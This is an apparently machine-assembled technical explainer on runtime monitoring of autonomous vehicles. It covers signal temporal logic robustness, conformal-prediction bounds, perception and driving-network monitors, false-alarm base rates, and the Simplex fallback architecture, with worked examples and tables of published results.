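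Comparing margins can be misleading even when they are all in the same unit. In a simulated drive, Quansah and Bonnah required a car to stay within 0.3 metres of its intended line and more than 5 metres from any obstacle. The margin for staying on the line can never exceed 0.3 metres, so that requirement looks closer to being violated whenever the nearest obstacle is more than 5.3 metres away, even if the car is perfectly on its line.

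With "or", the error can make a safe run look dangerous. *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023) gives the example of a car that must either keep its speed below 50 for 10 seconds or bring its engine above 2,700 revolutions per minute (rpm) within 30 seconds. If the speed never passes 5 and the engine never passes 1,000 rpm, the two margins are 45 and −1,700, and the robustness is 45. The speed margin can only lie between −70 and 50, so 45 is close to the best possible value, but it looks small beside engine margins in the thousands unless the reader knows that range.

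Zhang and colleagues call this the scale problem. They use robustness for falsification, a search for simulator inputs that make a system break a rule. The search changes the inputs step by step to try to push the robustness below zero. In a rule such as "whenever the engine exceeds 4,000 rpm, the speed exceeds 20", the engine's margin can hide the speed's margin completely, so the search gets no guidance from the speed. Measuring the engine in revolutions per hour would make this worse by turning the 4,000 into 240,000. Their algorithm works on one part of the rule at a time, so it never combines the two margins. It favours the part where earlier attempts lowered the robustness most, relative to that part's own scale. In their experiments, changing the units made almost no difference to its success.

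A monitor in a car isn't searching for anything, so it can use a simpler remedy, such as reporting each rule's margin separately or dividing each margin by a comfortable amount, which engineers have to choose.

Even a well-scaled distance can be a poor measure of danger. Two cars may both be half a metre inside their lane, with one driving parallel to the line and the other drifting towards it. In *Model Predictive Robustness of Signal Temporal Logic Predicates*, Lin, Li and Althoff (2022) instead generate many drivable paths for the car over a short horizon and count how often the statement in question ("the car is in this lane") keeps its present truth value. They rescale the result to a score between −1 and 1, so that statements about speed, distance and lanes become comparable. These scores cannot be computed while driving, because generating the paths takes too long and the future movements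 of other cars are unknown. The researchers therefore compute the scores beforehand on recorded traffic and train a statistical model to estimate them from the current situation. To keep an estimation error from reversing a verdict, they set any estimate with the wrong sign to zero.

### Forecasting the rest of the run

One second into the five-step example, the monitor has margins of 15.00 and 6.75 metres. The final robustness cannot exceed 6.75, since later steps can only lower the minimum, but these two margins don't determine whether the rule will hold. Predictive runtime verification uses a model trained on earlier runs to predict the remaining states, up to the end of the rule's time window, from the states so far. The monitor appends these predictions to the observed trace and computes the robustness as if the run were over.

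In *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2022) explain why predicting violations during a run is worthwhile even for a system that has passed its tests. Engineers may have shown before release that 99% of runs are safe, but the car's current run may be among the other 1%. The first seconds of a run often contain signs of whether it will be safe.

Lindemann and colleagues forecast with LSTMs, neural networks that read a sequence one step at a time. Their networks predict physical states, such as altitude or position in the lane, and the monitor then applies the rule to those states, so the rule can change without retraining the network.

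Suppose the model in the following-distance example predicts margins of 3, 11 and 15 metres for the remaining steps. The predicted robustness is 3 metres. This number is not much use by itself, because the forecast can be wrong and the number comes with no estimate of the error.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses a model's past errors to set a safety allowance for its next prediction. It works with any forecasting model, including an inaccurate one. Lindemann and colleagues apply it to robustness.

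1. Collect K runs that played no part in training the model. These are the calibration runs.
2. Stop each run at the same moment, let the model forecast the rest, and compute the predicted robustness. Subtract the robustness that the run really turned out to have. A positive error means that the forecast was too optimistic.
3. Choose an acceptable failure probability δ. Sort the K errors from smallest to largest and take the ⌈(K+1)(1−δ)⌉-th, where the brackets mean rounding up. Call this error C.
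4. In a new run, subtract C from the predicted robustness. If the result is above zero, the monitor reports that the rule will hold.

With K = 99 and δ = 0.05, 100 × 0.95 = 95, so C is the 95th smallest error. If that error is 1.8 metres, the forecast of 3 metres becomes a lower bound of 1.2 metres and the monitor clears the run. The true robustness was 1.69 metres, so the forecast was 1.31 metres too high, which is within the 1.8-metre allowance.

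If the new run and the 99 calibration runs come independently from the same conditions, the new run's error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among the 100 errors (leaving ties aside). It therefore has a 95% probability of being among the 95 smallest, in which case it is no larger than C. This holds for any error distribution and any model quality, but a poor model has larger errors, which lead to a larger C and fewer cleared runs.

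The method needs at least (1−δ)/δ calibration runs, so high confidence takes a lot of data. The minimum is 19 runs for δ = 0.05, 999 for δ = 0.001 and 999,999 for δ = 0.000001. With fewer runs, the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list of errors, and C is infinite.

### What the 95% refers to

The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1−δ, the true robustness is no lower than the predicted robustness minus C. Lindemann and colleagues point out that this probability is an average over the random choice of both the calibration runs and the new run, so it does not apply separately to every kind of situation. If one run in six takes place in dense traffic, a monitor whose bounds are valid in 99% of ordinary runs but only 75% of dense-traffic runs would still average 95%.

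Even if the bound holds in 95% of all runs, fewer than 95% of the cleared runs may be safe. If the bound fails in 5 runs out of 100 and the monitor clears only 20, then in the worst case all 5 failures are among those 20, and a quarter of the clearances are wrong.

The guarantee also covers only one check at one chosen moment. A monitor that repeats the check ten times during a drive, each time with δ = 0.05, could have up to a 50% chance that at least one of its ten bounds is wrong. Finally, a lower bound below zero means only that the monitor cannot rule out a violation at the chosen confidence, not that one will occur.

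### Tests on a simulated aircraft and car

Lindemann and colleagues tried the method in two simulators with δ = 0.05. In one, an F-16 fighter manoeuvred to avoid hitting the ground, and the rule was that it must not drop below 750 metres in the next two seconds. They trained the network on 1,520 runs, calibrated it on 5,680 and tested it on 100.

In the driving simulator CARLA, two neural-network controllers had to steer a car through a long 180-degree left turn. One was trained to imitate an expert driver, and the other used a control barrier function, a mathematical condition meant to keep the car within safe limits. Each controller had 700 training runs, 200 calibration runs and 100 test runs. One rule allowed the car to stray at most 2.25 metres from the centre of the lane after the first 10 seconds. The other required that if the car strayed by 1.25 metres or more, it begin a five-second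 stretch closer to the centre within the next five seconds.

| Test | Runs in which the bound held, out of 100 | Runs cleared that then broke the rule |
|---|---|---|
| F-16, altitude | 96 | 0 |
| Imitation controller, 2.25-metre limit | 95 | 1 |
| Barrier controller, 2.25-metre limit | 95 | 0 |
| Imitation controller, return to centre | 98 | 1 |
| Barrier controller, return to centre | 92 | 2 |

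The 92 is below the target of 95, but a difference of this size is unremarkable with only 100 test runs. The results broadly agree with the theory, but they are a weak test of it because the calibration and test runs came from the same simulator with the same settings.

The F-16 study also included an "indirect" version of the method, which puts an allowance on the predicted altitude at every time step and then computes the worst robustness that these allowances permit. This shows which part of a rule may be violated and when. But for the allowances to hold at all 200 steps together, the method divides δ by 200, which leaves 0.00025 per step and requires at least 3,999 calibration runs. With 5,680 runs, the formula sets the allowance at each step to the 5,680th smallest error, which is the largest in the calibration set. This helps explain why the indirect bounds were more conservative than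 the direct ones. Lindemann and colleagues used only the direct method in the car study, which had 200 calibration runs per controller.

### When traffic or weather changes

The ranking argument fails if the new run comes from different conditions. For example, all 99 calibration runs might have taken place on dry roads in light traffic, while the new run takes place in heavy rain. Other cars brake earlier and less evenly in the rain, and the model makes larger errors. The new error then tends to rank near the top of the list, so it exceeds C more than 5% of the time. The monitor still reports 95% confidence, because its calculation has not changed. Statisticians call this change in conditions a distribution shift. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) lists weather, traffic and the move from a simulator to the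 real world as causes.

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, extend a correction from that earlier work to groups of robots. Engineers first assume a limit ε on the size of the shift. One measure of size is total variation distance, the largest change in the probability of any event, so an ε of 0.03 allows a change of at most 3 percentage points. In the worst case, the whole shift makes large errors more common. For this measure, the monitor therefore adds ε to its target probability of 1−δ and uses the ⌈(K+1)(1−δ+ε)⌉-th smallest error. With K = 99, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.03, that is the 98th smallest error instead of the 95th. If ε reaches δ, there is no finite bound, however many calibration runs the engineers collect.

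Zhao and colleagues tested this in a simulator in which drones fly past 14 obstacles. The drones aimed for a speed of 6 in the calibration runs and 5.9 in the test runs. Five drones flew at once, and the monitor observed one of them and predicted whether it would stay off the ground, miss the obstacles and reach its goal. The failure probability was 0.2, so the target was a valid bound in 80% of runs. They estimated ε at 0.172 from samples of both conditions. With this value, the formula above selects the 487th of 500 errors, compared with the 401st without the correction. Over 50 repetitions of 100 test runs each, the share of runs in which the corrected method gave a valid bound was centred above the 80% target.

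A further test added a communication rule that the drone must always have a fast enough link to some drone flying low enough to reach an observer on the ground. In this test, the uncorrected method fell short of 80% with five drones. The calculation during flight took about 0.05 seconds with five drones and 0.09 seconds with ten, excluding the forecast. A version that bounds each drone's position to show the reasons for the result took 3 to 8 seconds.

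A valid bound can still be of little use. In a further comparison with a target of 70%, the bounds held in 78% of runs with an LSTM, 69% with a convolutional network and 87% with a transformer. The transformer's forecasts were the worst of the three, but its bounds held most often because its large errors produced a large allowance. Those bounds were often far below the true robustness.

The correction can greatly loosen the bound even when conditions change little. The drones' target speed changed by less than 2%, but the estimated shift was 0.172. With a 95% guarantee (δ = 0.05), a shift that large leaves no finite bound under total variation distance. The change from a dry road to a snowstorm is presumably much larger.

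Zhao and colleagues estimated ε by comparing calibration runs with runs under the new conditions, but a robotaxi company facing the first snow of the year has no runs under those conditions yet. The researchers acknowledge that ε is often unknown in practice and suggest treating it as a setting that makes the monitor more or less cautious. The guarantee then holds only if the conditions have changed no more than the engineers assumed.

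Detectors for unfamiliar inputs may give some sign that this assumption has failed. In *Watchdogs and Oracles*, Ferrando (2025) suggests that a monitor should discard unreliable forecasts and return to ordinary monitoring of what has already happened. The suggestion concerns forecasts made by language models, but it seems sensible for other forecasting models. A monitor that does this loses its early warning but avoids reporting unsupported confidence levels.

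### SENTIL on a Raspberry Pi

The tool SENTIL, by Quansah and Bonnah of Baylor University, checks STL rules, including rules that contain a probability, such as "the chance of keeping a safe distance for the next ten seconds is at least 99%". Engineers first fit a model of the sensors' noise to pairs of true values and sensor readings. For each new reading, SENTIL uses this model to generate many possible true signals, computes the rule's robustness on each, and estimates the probability as the share with positive robustness. These calculations have to finish before the next sensor reading arrives.

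Such estimates can need many samples. Under the standard bound that SENTIL uses, estimating a probability to within 0.01 with 95% confidence takes about 18,400 samples. An error of 0.01 is as large as the entire chance of failure allowed by a rule that requires 99% success.

SENTIL saves time on "always" and "eventually" by not searching the whole time window again at every step. When a new margin arrives, SENTIL deletes all older margins that are larger, since the new one will stay in the window longer. The smallest margin is always at the front of the list. In the five-step example, only the 1.69 is left after second 2.

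Quansah and Bonnah ran SENTIL on a Raspberry Pi 4, a computer that costs about $55 and draws less than 4 watts, in the boot of an autonomous vehicle. The vehicle drove 87 kilometres on city streets and highways in 120 minutes. Sensor data arrived 85 times a second, so SENTIL had 11.76 milliseconds to check all 60 specifications each time. It met all 612,000 deadlines. The average check took 9.57 milliseconds and the slowest took 11.09, and memory use stayed at 12.3 megabytes.

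This is good evidence that the computing load is manageable, at least for one vehicle and one set of rules. But the average check used 81% of the available time, and if the time grows in proportion to the number of rules, about four more would have pushed the slowest check past the deadline. The comparison with the older tool RTAMT is less convincing. Quansah and Bonnah write that RTAMT needs 47 milliseconds for equivalent work and so exceeds the deadline by a factor of 47, but 47 milliseconds is only four times the deadline.

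The trial provides much less evidence about detection accuracy. SENTIL reported 23 violations, including three in which the estimated probability of avoiding a collision fell below its threshold in dense merging traffic. Quansah and Bonnah describe these as actionable information, but they report no independent record of what happened on the road, so nobody can tell how many of the 23 were real or how many violations SENTIL missed. They also checked the tool's statistics on artificial data with known answers, where its usual 95% intervals contained the true probability 93.6% to 96.7% of the time. This check shows that the sampling works when the noise model is right, but not that the noise model fits the vehicle's sensors or that the vehicle's software had noticed every pedestrian.

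To measure accuracy, someone would have to mark every moment in a recording of the drive when the vehicle actually broke one of the 60 rules, then compare those moments with the alarms. Two hours of driving would still give only a rough estimate, because even if all 23 alarms were correct, the long-run share of false alarms could plausibly be as high as 12%.

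## Monitoring learned perception and driving components

The monitors described so far check quantities such as speed and distance, and they rely on the car to measure these correctly. In a self-driving car, many of the measurements come from neural networks trained on examples to find pedestrians, signs and lanes in camera images. In some cars, a network also drives. These networks are hard to monitor because nobody can state precisely what a correct output is.

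### No formula for a pedestrian

An engineer can write "the gap must be at least 15 metres" as a formula, but not "this part of the image shows a pedestrian". That formula would have to include a child half hidden by a parked car and a person carrying a mattress, but exclude a face on a poster. Engineers train networks on labelled images instead. Before release, they can compare the network's output with human labels on recorded images, but a monitor on the road has no such labels to use.

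Steering is harder still. Stocco, Weiss and colleagues (2019) explain in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* that the best steering angle in a new situation is generally unknown, and that it is hard to decide in advance how large a deviation counts as an error. Several slightly wrong angles in a row may be harmless or may take the car off the road. They therefore define misbehaviour by what happens to the whole car, such as a collision or a departure from the road. This gives a clear test oracle, but it detects misbehaviour too late to prevent it.

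A rule monitor that relies on the same network inherits its errors, just as the closed-road monitor misses a closure when the car's cameras miss the sign. It can also report violations that did not occur. For example, under the rule G(pedestrian_ahead → braking), if the network mistakes a poster for a pedestrian, the proposition *pedestrian_ahead* evaluates to true, and the monitor reports a violation when the car correctly keeps going.

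Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) warn in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* that a second network added to compute the proposition is often slow, brittle and a poor match for the meaning of the rule. They instead apply temporal logic directly to embeddings, the lists of numbers that a network produces to summarize its input. They tested this on robots handling objects, not on cars, and the method still relies on a learned network to produce the embeddings.

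Most monitors for learned components check for signs that often accompany errors, such as an unfamiliar image or a detected object that flickers in and out of view. They don't check whether the output itself is correct.

### Unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution detection compares new inputs with a network's training data and raises an alarm when they differ too much. The change can be sudden or slow. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the examples of a lighting failure in a robot's warehouse and the gradual growth of plants around a farm robot. A detector that looks only at single images may miss slow changes, because no image differs much from the one before.

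In 2019, Stocco, Weiss and colleagues presented SelfOracle, an early detector for driving. It passes images from the car's front camera through an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image into a small set of numbers and then tries to rebuild the image from them. An autoencoder trained on sunny roads rebuilds images of sunny roads well but snowy ones badly. SelfOracle computes the average squared difference between the pixels of the real and rebuilt images, then averages this error over recent frames so that one odd frame does not cause an alarm.

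Setting the alarm threshold requires no examples of failure. The researchers fit a Gamma distribution, a standard curve for positive quantities, to the errors from ordinary driving. They choose an acceptable false-alarm rate and set the threshold so that this share of the distribution lies above it. In one of their examples, the distribution has shape 15 and rate 392, so the average error is 15/392, about 0.038. Accepting false alarms on 5% of ordinary images gives a threshold of about 0.056, and accepting 1% gives about 0.065.

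Stocco, Weiss and colleagues tested SelfOracle in Udacity's driving simulator, with three driving networks on three tracks. The networks had learned to drive in sunshine, and the tests added darkness, rain, snow and fog. An alarm counted as a success only if it came within a three-second window that ended more than four seconds before the car crashed or left the road. The researchers compared SelfOracle with the input check from an earlier tool, DeepRoad, which measures how far an image lies from a sample of training images.

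| Monitor and intended false-alarm rate | Failures caught | False alarms in sunshine | False alarms in changed conditions | Share of alarms that were real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfOracle, best autoencoder, 5% | 77% | 4.6% | 11.9% | 28% |
| SelfOracle, same autoencoder, 1% | 56% | 0.2% | 5.2% | 32% |
| SelfOracle, network that predicts the next image, 5% | 10% | 0% | 0.7% | 31% |
| DeepRoad, 5% | 33% | 5.4% | 9.7% | 12% |

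The false-alarm columns give the share of safe windows with an alarm. The paper's introduction gives the 77% at a false-alarm rate of 1%, but its results table gives 77% only for the 5% setting. The threshold worked as intended in sunshine but produced more than twice as many false alarms when the weather changed.

SelfOracle's accuracy fell only slightly when the researchers asked for warnings up to six seconds before a failure. They advise caution because the tests contained unusual weather almost throughout. Some of the "early warnings" were probably reactions to the weather and would have occurred whether or not a failure followed.

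An input detector also misses failures on familiar images. If a network steers badly on a sunny bend it was trained on, the autoencoder may reconstruct the image accurately and raise no alarm.

### Attention and uncertainty

*ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) tries to catch such failures using attention maps of the driving network, which show how strongly each pixel influences the steering angle. To make a map, the tool computes how much the angle would change if each pixel changed slightly, and averages the results over 20 copies of the image with random noise added. The influential pixels lie mostly along the edges of the lane in normal driving, but many of them lie in the background before a failure.

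ThirdEye can turn the maps into a score by averaging the pixel values, measuring the change from one map to the next, or using an autoencoder to measure how unusual each map is. It sets the threshold as SelfOracle does, with an intended false-alarm rate of 5%. Stocco and colleagues tested it on 349 failures in the Udacity simulator. About a third came from bad weather or lighting, and the rest from driving networks that the researchers had deliberately damaged, for example by training them on wrong labels. The version that measures changes between maps caught 98% of the failures three seconds ahead, compared with 75% for SelfOracle. For the damaged networks alone, the figures were 100% and 54%.

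Uncertainty estimates use disagreement between predictions for the same image instead of attention. A deep ensemble consists of several copies of a network, each trained from a different random starting point. All of them receive the same image, and the monitor computes how much their steering angles vary. Monte Carlo dropout runs a single network many times on each image, with different neurons randomly switched off each time. In both methods, a wide spread of predictions suggests that the training data did not prepare the network for the image.

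*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) compared these methods with the two older tools on 265 simulated failures. The table shows its results alongside those from the ThirdEye study, averaged over warnings one, two and three seconds before a failure.

| Monitor | ThirdEye study: failures caught | ThirdEye study: alarms that were real | 2024 study: failures caught | 2024 study: alarms that were real |
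|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfOracle | 86% | 31% | 79% | 60% |
| ThirdEye | 99% | 44% | 88% | 24% |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 32 runs | – | – | 92% | 37% |
| Ensemble of 5 networks | – | – | 94% | 78% |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | – | – | 94% | 96% |

The ensembles performed best. The small ensemble took 2.5 milliseconds per image, compared with 12.8 for SelfOracle. ThirdEye was about a hundred times slower than the ensembles.

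SelfOracle and ThirdEye ranked in the opposite order in the two studies, although both studies used the same simulator and mostly the same test drives. Grewal and colleagues matched the length of the warning windows to each recording's real frame rate and reported each monitor's results at its best threshold. If such choices can reverse a ranking, the exact percentages are a poor guide to how the monitors would perform on a road. The driving task was also simple, since the car only had to stay on a track at about 30 miles per hour.

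The networks in an ensemble all learn from the same images, so they can agree on the same wrong answer. If no training image showed a pedestrian with an umbrella, five networks may all miss such a pedestrian, and a monitor that checks for disagreement would not detect the error.

### Consistency over time and between sensors

Consistency checks find errors without knowing the correct output for any single image. They use facts about the world, for example, that a pedestrian cannot vanish for a tenth of a second and then return.

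Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021), in *PerceMon*, present a monitor for rules of this kind. Its input is the list of objects that the perception software reports in each frame, with a type, an identification number, a confidence score and a bounding box (a rectangle around the object) for each. Ordinary temporal logic handles a fixed set of signals, whereas the number of objects in view keeps changing. PerceMon therefore uses an extended logic that can refer to "every object in this frame" and compare boxes from different frames. The researchers monitored two rules:

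- If an object has a confidence above 0.8 and is not near the edge of the image, it must also have been in the previous frame with a confidence above 0.7.
- An object's box must overlap its box in the previous frame by at least 30%.

Engineers choose these thresholds by hand. Suppose a cyclist's box is 40 pixels wide and moves 30 pixels sideways between frames. The overlap is 10/40, or 25%, so the monitor reports a violation. The tracking software may have confused two cyclists, or one cyclist may be close to the camera and moving fast. A correct detection can also break the first rule, as when a child steps out from behind a van and appears in the middle of the image without having been in the previous frame. An object that the software never detects breaks neither rule.

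Balakrishnan and colleagues connected PerceMon to the CARLA driving simulator and the object detector YOLO. They staged scenes in which detectors often fail, such as a cyclist crossing a dark road. With ten objects in view, checking a rule took at most about 0.6 milliseconds per frame. They measured only computing time, not how many perception errors the rules catch or how often they raise false alarms.

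Comparing sensor outputs can catch some objects that the camera software never detects. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, might pick up something the size of a person where the camera software reports an empty road. The monitor can identify this disagreement but not which sensor is right. Engineers must also decide how far apart two position estimates can be before they count as a disagreement, since the sensors measure at slightly different times. If both sensors miss the object, perhaps because a truck blocks the view, the monitor raises no alarm.

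### Newer driving models

The networks in the early studies output little more than a steering angle. Newer end-to-end driving models use camera images to plan a path through traffic, and keep internal descriptions of other road users, the car itself and the road. Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *SRP*, built a monitor that reads these descriptions. Unlike SelfOracle, it learns from recorded failures. It computes a weighted sum for each part of the description to indicate risk, then combines the sums so that one dangerous vehicle can raise the overall score even if the rest of the scene is harmless.

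The researchers tested the monitor on three driving models in CARLA. They counted collisions, missed red lights or stop signs, and departures from the route as failures, and the monitor had to raise an alarm in the two seconds before each one. The baseline was a much simpler monitor that measured how much the car's plans and controls had changed in recent frames. For both monitors, they set the threshold so that at most 5% of safe frames raised an alarm.

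| Driving model | Failures caught by the new monitor | Failures caught by the plan-change check | Average warning from the new monitor, counting misses as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveTransformer | 50% | 51% | 0.70 s |
| UniAD | 73% | 57% | 1.12 s |
| VAD | 71% | 72% | 1.23 s |

The new monitor gave an average of 1.4 to 1.7 seconds of warning for the failures it caught. The simple check caught about as many failures on two of the three models. These figures are somewhat inflated because Liang and colleagues chose the thresholds on the test drives. When they fixed the thresholds beforehand, as a carmaker would have to, the new monitor caught 44% of DriveTransformer's failures and the simple check caught 60%. The new monitor still caught more failures than the simple check on UniAD, and it caught about 70% of failures on another 220 routes for all three driving models. But alarms on 5% of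 safe frames would add up to three minutes of false alarms per hour of safe driving.

Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) examined VAD on recordings from real roads in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*. They counted a plan as bad if it strayed more than 2 metres on average from the human driver's path over three seconds, or if it led to a collision that the human avoided. About 31% of plans were bad. They compared monitors by the probability that a randomly chosen bad plan gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen good one, which would be 0.5 for a monitor that assigned scores at random.

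The unfamiliarity of the camera images was useless for predicting bad plans, scoring 0.500. A monitor trained on VAD's internal planning data scored 0.844. One that used no internal data, only the car's motion, the navigation command and the planned path, scored 0.900. Input novelty worked better for another network, which maps the lanes around the car. Unfamiliarity in that network's internal bird's-eye view scored 0.729 for predicting large map errors, so an out-of-distribution detector that helps with one component can be useless for another.

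A weak monitor can also get a high score. Advani and colleagues found that monitors scored up to 0.925 overall at predicting errors in the planned direction of travel, but only because such errors are common in turns and rare on straight roads. On sharply curved paths, every monitor did little better than chance. Monitors scored only about 0.70 at predicting plans that passed within a metre of another road user. VAD never controlled the car in these recordings, so a plan that differed from the human driver's was not necessarily unsafe.

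### Results from real cars

The studies on real vehicles try to predict when the driver will take over from the automation. *BATON* (2026) uses recordings from cars running openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance program. With the threshold set to allow one false alarm per hour of driving, the best model predicted 28% of takeovers. Its median earliest warning came three seconds before the takeover, the longest lead time the test allowed. Openpilot's driving model also predicts its own disengagements. On the recordings that included those predictions, it did better than chance but far worse than a simple model from the study, though this evidence is weak because the comparison used only five test routes.

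*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) reports a similar detection rate. The monitor caught 102 of 308 disengagements (33%), with a median warning of one second and false alarms in 2.3% of safe driving windows. It caught only 20% of disengagements at least one second early. A looser threshold caught 57%, with false alarms in 5.3% of the short intervals that make up each window. Because a window counts as a false alarm if any of its intervals contains one, the rate per window was 10%. A false-alarm rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it is measured per interval or per window.

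These detection rates are much lower than the 90% or more that the best monitors reached in the Udacity simulator. The two sets of results aren't directly comparable, because a takeover is only a rough sign of a failure. Drivers also take over because they want to change route or feel like driving, and no monitor of the car's software could predict that. Still, the gap is a good reason not to expect monitors to do as well on the road as they did in the simulator.

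### Why most alarms are false

Even a monitor with excellent detection rates can produce mostly false alarms if hazards are rare. Suppose that a hazard occurs in 1 of every 10,000 minutes of driving, and that a monitor catches 95% of hazards and raises a false alarm in 1% of safe minutes. A fleet that drives a million minutes then has:

- 100 minutes with a hazard, of which the monitor catches 95;
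- 999,900 safe minutes, of which 9,999 have a false alarm.

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are real, or about 0.9%. In general, if p is the share of minutes with a hazard, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of real alarms is

dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

Catching every hazard would raise the share of alarms that are real to only about 1.0%. Reducing false alarms helps far more. For half of all alarms to be real, the monitor would have to limit false alarms to about 1 in every 10,500 safe minutes, or one every 175 hours.

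This is why the shares of real alarms in the simulator studies do not apply on the road. In the SelfOracle experiment, nearly 6% of the windows in changed conditions came shortly before a failure, and 28% of the alarms were real. If only one window in 10,000 came shortly before a failure, about 0.17% of the alarms would be real, assuming the same detection rate and the false-alarm rate measured in sunshine.

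Ninety-nine false alarms for each real one may be acceptable if the car responds to each alarm by slowing down slightly, but not if it stops on a freeway each time.

### Persistence and multiple signals

A persistence check raises an alarm only after a warning sign has lasted for some time. For example, a monitor might check ten images a second, wrongly flag 1% of them, and raise an alarm only after flagging five in a row. If the errors were independent, the chance of wrongly flagging any given five images in a row would be 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. But glare that causes an error in one image is usually still there in the next four, so the real improvement is much smaller.

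Waiting for four more images also uses up 0.4 seconds, a large part of the one-second median warning in the takeover study. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) treats out-of-distribution detection as the problem of detecting when the statistical pattern of prediction errors changes. It judges a detector by its worst-case average delay and the mean time between false alarms, and a stricter threshold lengthens both.

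Smoothing scores over time can also hide real warnings. In the ThirdEye experiments, the version that measures changes between attention maps caught 99% of failures when it used the highest score in each time window, but only 67% when it used the average, evidently because some warning signs were brief. Averaging did not reduce false alarms enough to compensate, as the share of alarms that were real fell from 44% to 38%.

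Having the car respond only when two monitors both raise an alarm works better, if the monitors make different errors. Suppose each has the 95% detection rate and 1% false alarm rate from the earlier example. If their errors are independent, both detect 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, of hazards, and both raise a false alarm in 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%, of safe minutes. The share of alarms that are real rises from 0.9% to 47%.

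Correlated errors remove most of that gain. The table holds joint detection at 90% and varies only how often the second monitor gives a false alarm when the first one does.

| Second monitor repeats the first one's false alarms | Joint false alarms, share of safe minutes | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of the time (independent) | 0.01% | 47% |
| 10% of the time | 0.1% | 8% |
| 50% of the time | 0.5% | 1.8% |
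| Always | 1% | 0.9% |

Two monitors that read the same camera image could easily be in one of the lower rows, since low sun or a dirty lens affects both. Signals from different sources are more likely to help. In the VAD study, the navigation command predicted bad plans with a score of 0.753 when combined with the car's motion, 0.815 with the planned path, and 0.900 with both. Adding the network's internal planning data brought no further improvement (0.890), presumably because the car's motion and planned path already contained most of its information about bad plans.

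Engineers can instead catch more hazards by responding when either monitor raises an alarm. If the monitors' errors were independent, the pair would miss only 0.25% of hazards but raise nearly twice as many false alarms. If both monitors miss the same hazards, such as a pedestrian in fog, the second adds only false alarms. Engineers can soon measure how often the monitors share false alarms from ordinary driving, but they can observe shared misses only during hazards. At one hazard per 10,000 minutes, a fleet would need almost 17,000 hours of driving to encounter 100 hazards. Each monitor would miss about five of them, too few to estimate reliably how often the two fail together.

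## What the system does when a monitor raises an alarm

An alarm prevents a crash only if the car then does something safer than it was about to do. *Runtime assurance* is an architecture in which a monitor can switch control from a complex controller to a simpler, trusted one. Its best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) credits to a 1998 paper by Seto, Krogh and colleagues.

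### The Simplex architecture

A Simplex system has three parts:

- The complex controller does the normal driving. It may be a neural network or any other software that nobody has been able to prove safe.
- The fallback controller is simple enough for engineers to verify. It keeps the system safe, often at the cost of speed or comfort.
- The decision module contains the monitor and the switching rule. It checks each command from the complex controller and determines which controller's output reaches the steering and brakes.

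The complex controller can be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which keeps aircraft from flying into the ground. Its fallback is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up.

The decision module has to switch to the fallback before the system breaks a safety rule, while the state is still *recoverable*. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state recoverable if the fallback can keep the system within its safety limits from that point on. A car one metre from a wall at 50 km/h has not yet hit the wall, but its state is not recoverable because the fallback can no longer prevent the crash.

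The guarantee covers only faults in the complex controller. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the fallback and the decision module must both run correctly in every control cycle. If all three parts share a computer and its operating system crashes, the car loses the fallback and the decision module along with the complex controller.

### The latest safe moment to brake

Suppose a car is approaching a stationary obstacle at speed v, and its fallback is to brake as hard as it can. During the delay r before the brakes take hold, the car travels v·r. Braking at a constant rate b then takes another v²/(2b). The latest safe switching distance is therefore

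d = v·r + v²/(2b)

This is the earlier formula for a safe following distance, with the speed of the car in front set to zero. At 15 metres per second (54 km/h), with a delay of half a second and braking at 6 metres per second squared, the car travels 7.5 metres during the delay and 18.75 metres while braking, so it needs 26.25 metres to stop.

A monitor that checks the distance only at intervals has to switch slightly earlier. If it leaves the complex controller in charge, the car may accelerate until the next check. Let T be the time between checks and a the highest possible acceleration. The complex controller may keep control only if

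d ≥ vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)r + (v + aT)²/(2b)

The first two terms are the distance the car can cover before the next check, and the remaining terms are its stopping distance from the highest speed it could reach by then. With ten checks a second and an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, the threshold rises from 26.25 to 28.4 metres.

Near this limit, if the switch comes 5 metres late (a third of a second at this speed), the car hits the obstacle at 28 km/h.

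Engineers also have to assume a value for b, and the right value depends on the road. The table shows what happens at 15 metres per second when the assumed value differs from the actual one. The car always brakes as hard as the road allows.

| Assumed braking (m/s²) | Switching distance | Dry road that allows 8 m/s² | Slippery road that allows 3 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 21.6 m | Stops just in time | Hits the obstacle at 43 km/h |
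| 6 | 26.3 m | Stops 4.7 m short | Hits the obstacle at 38 km/h |
| 3 | 45.0 m | Stops 23.4 m short | Stops just in time |
| 2 | 63.8 m | Stops 42.2 m short | Stops 18.8 m short |

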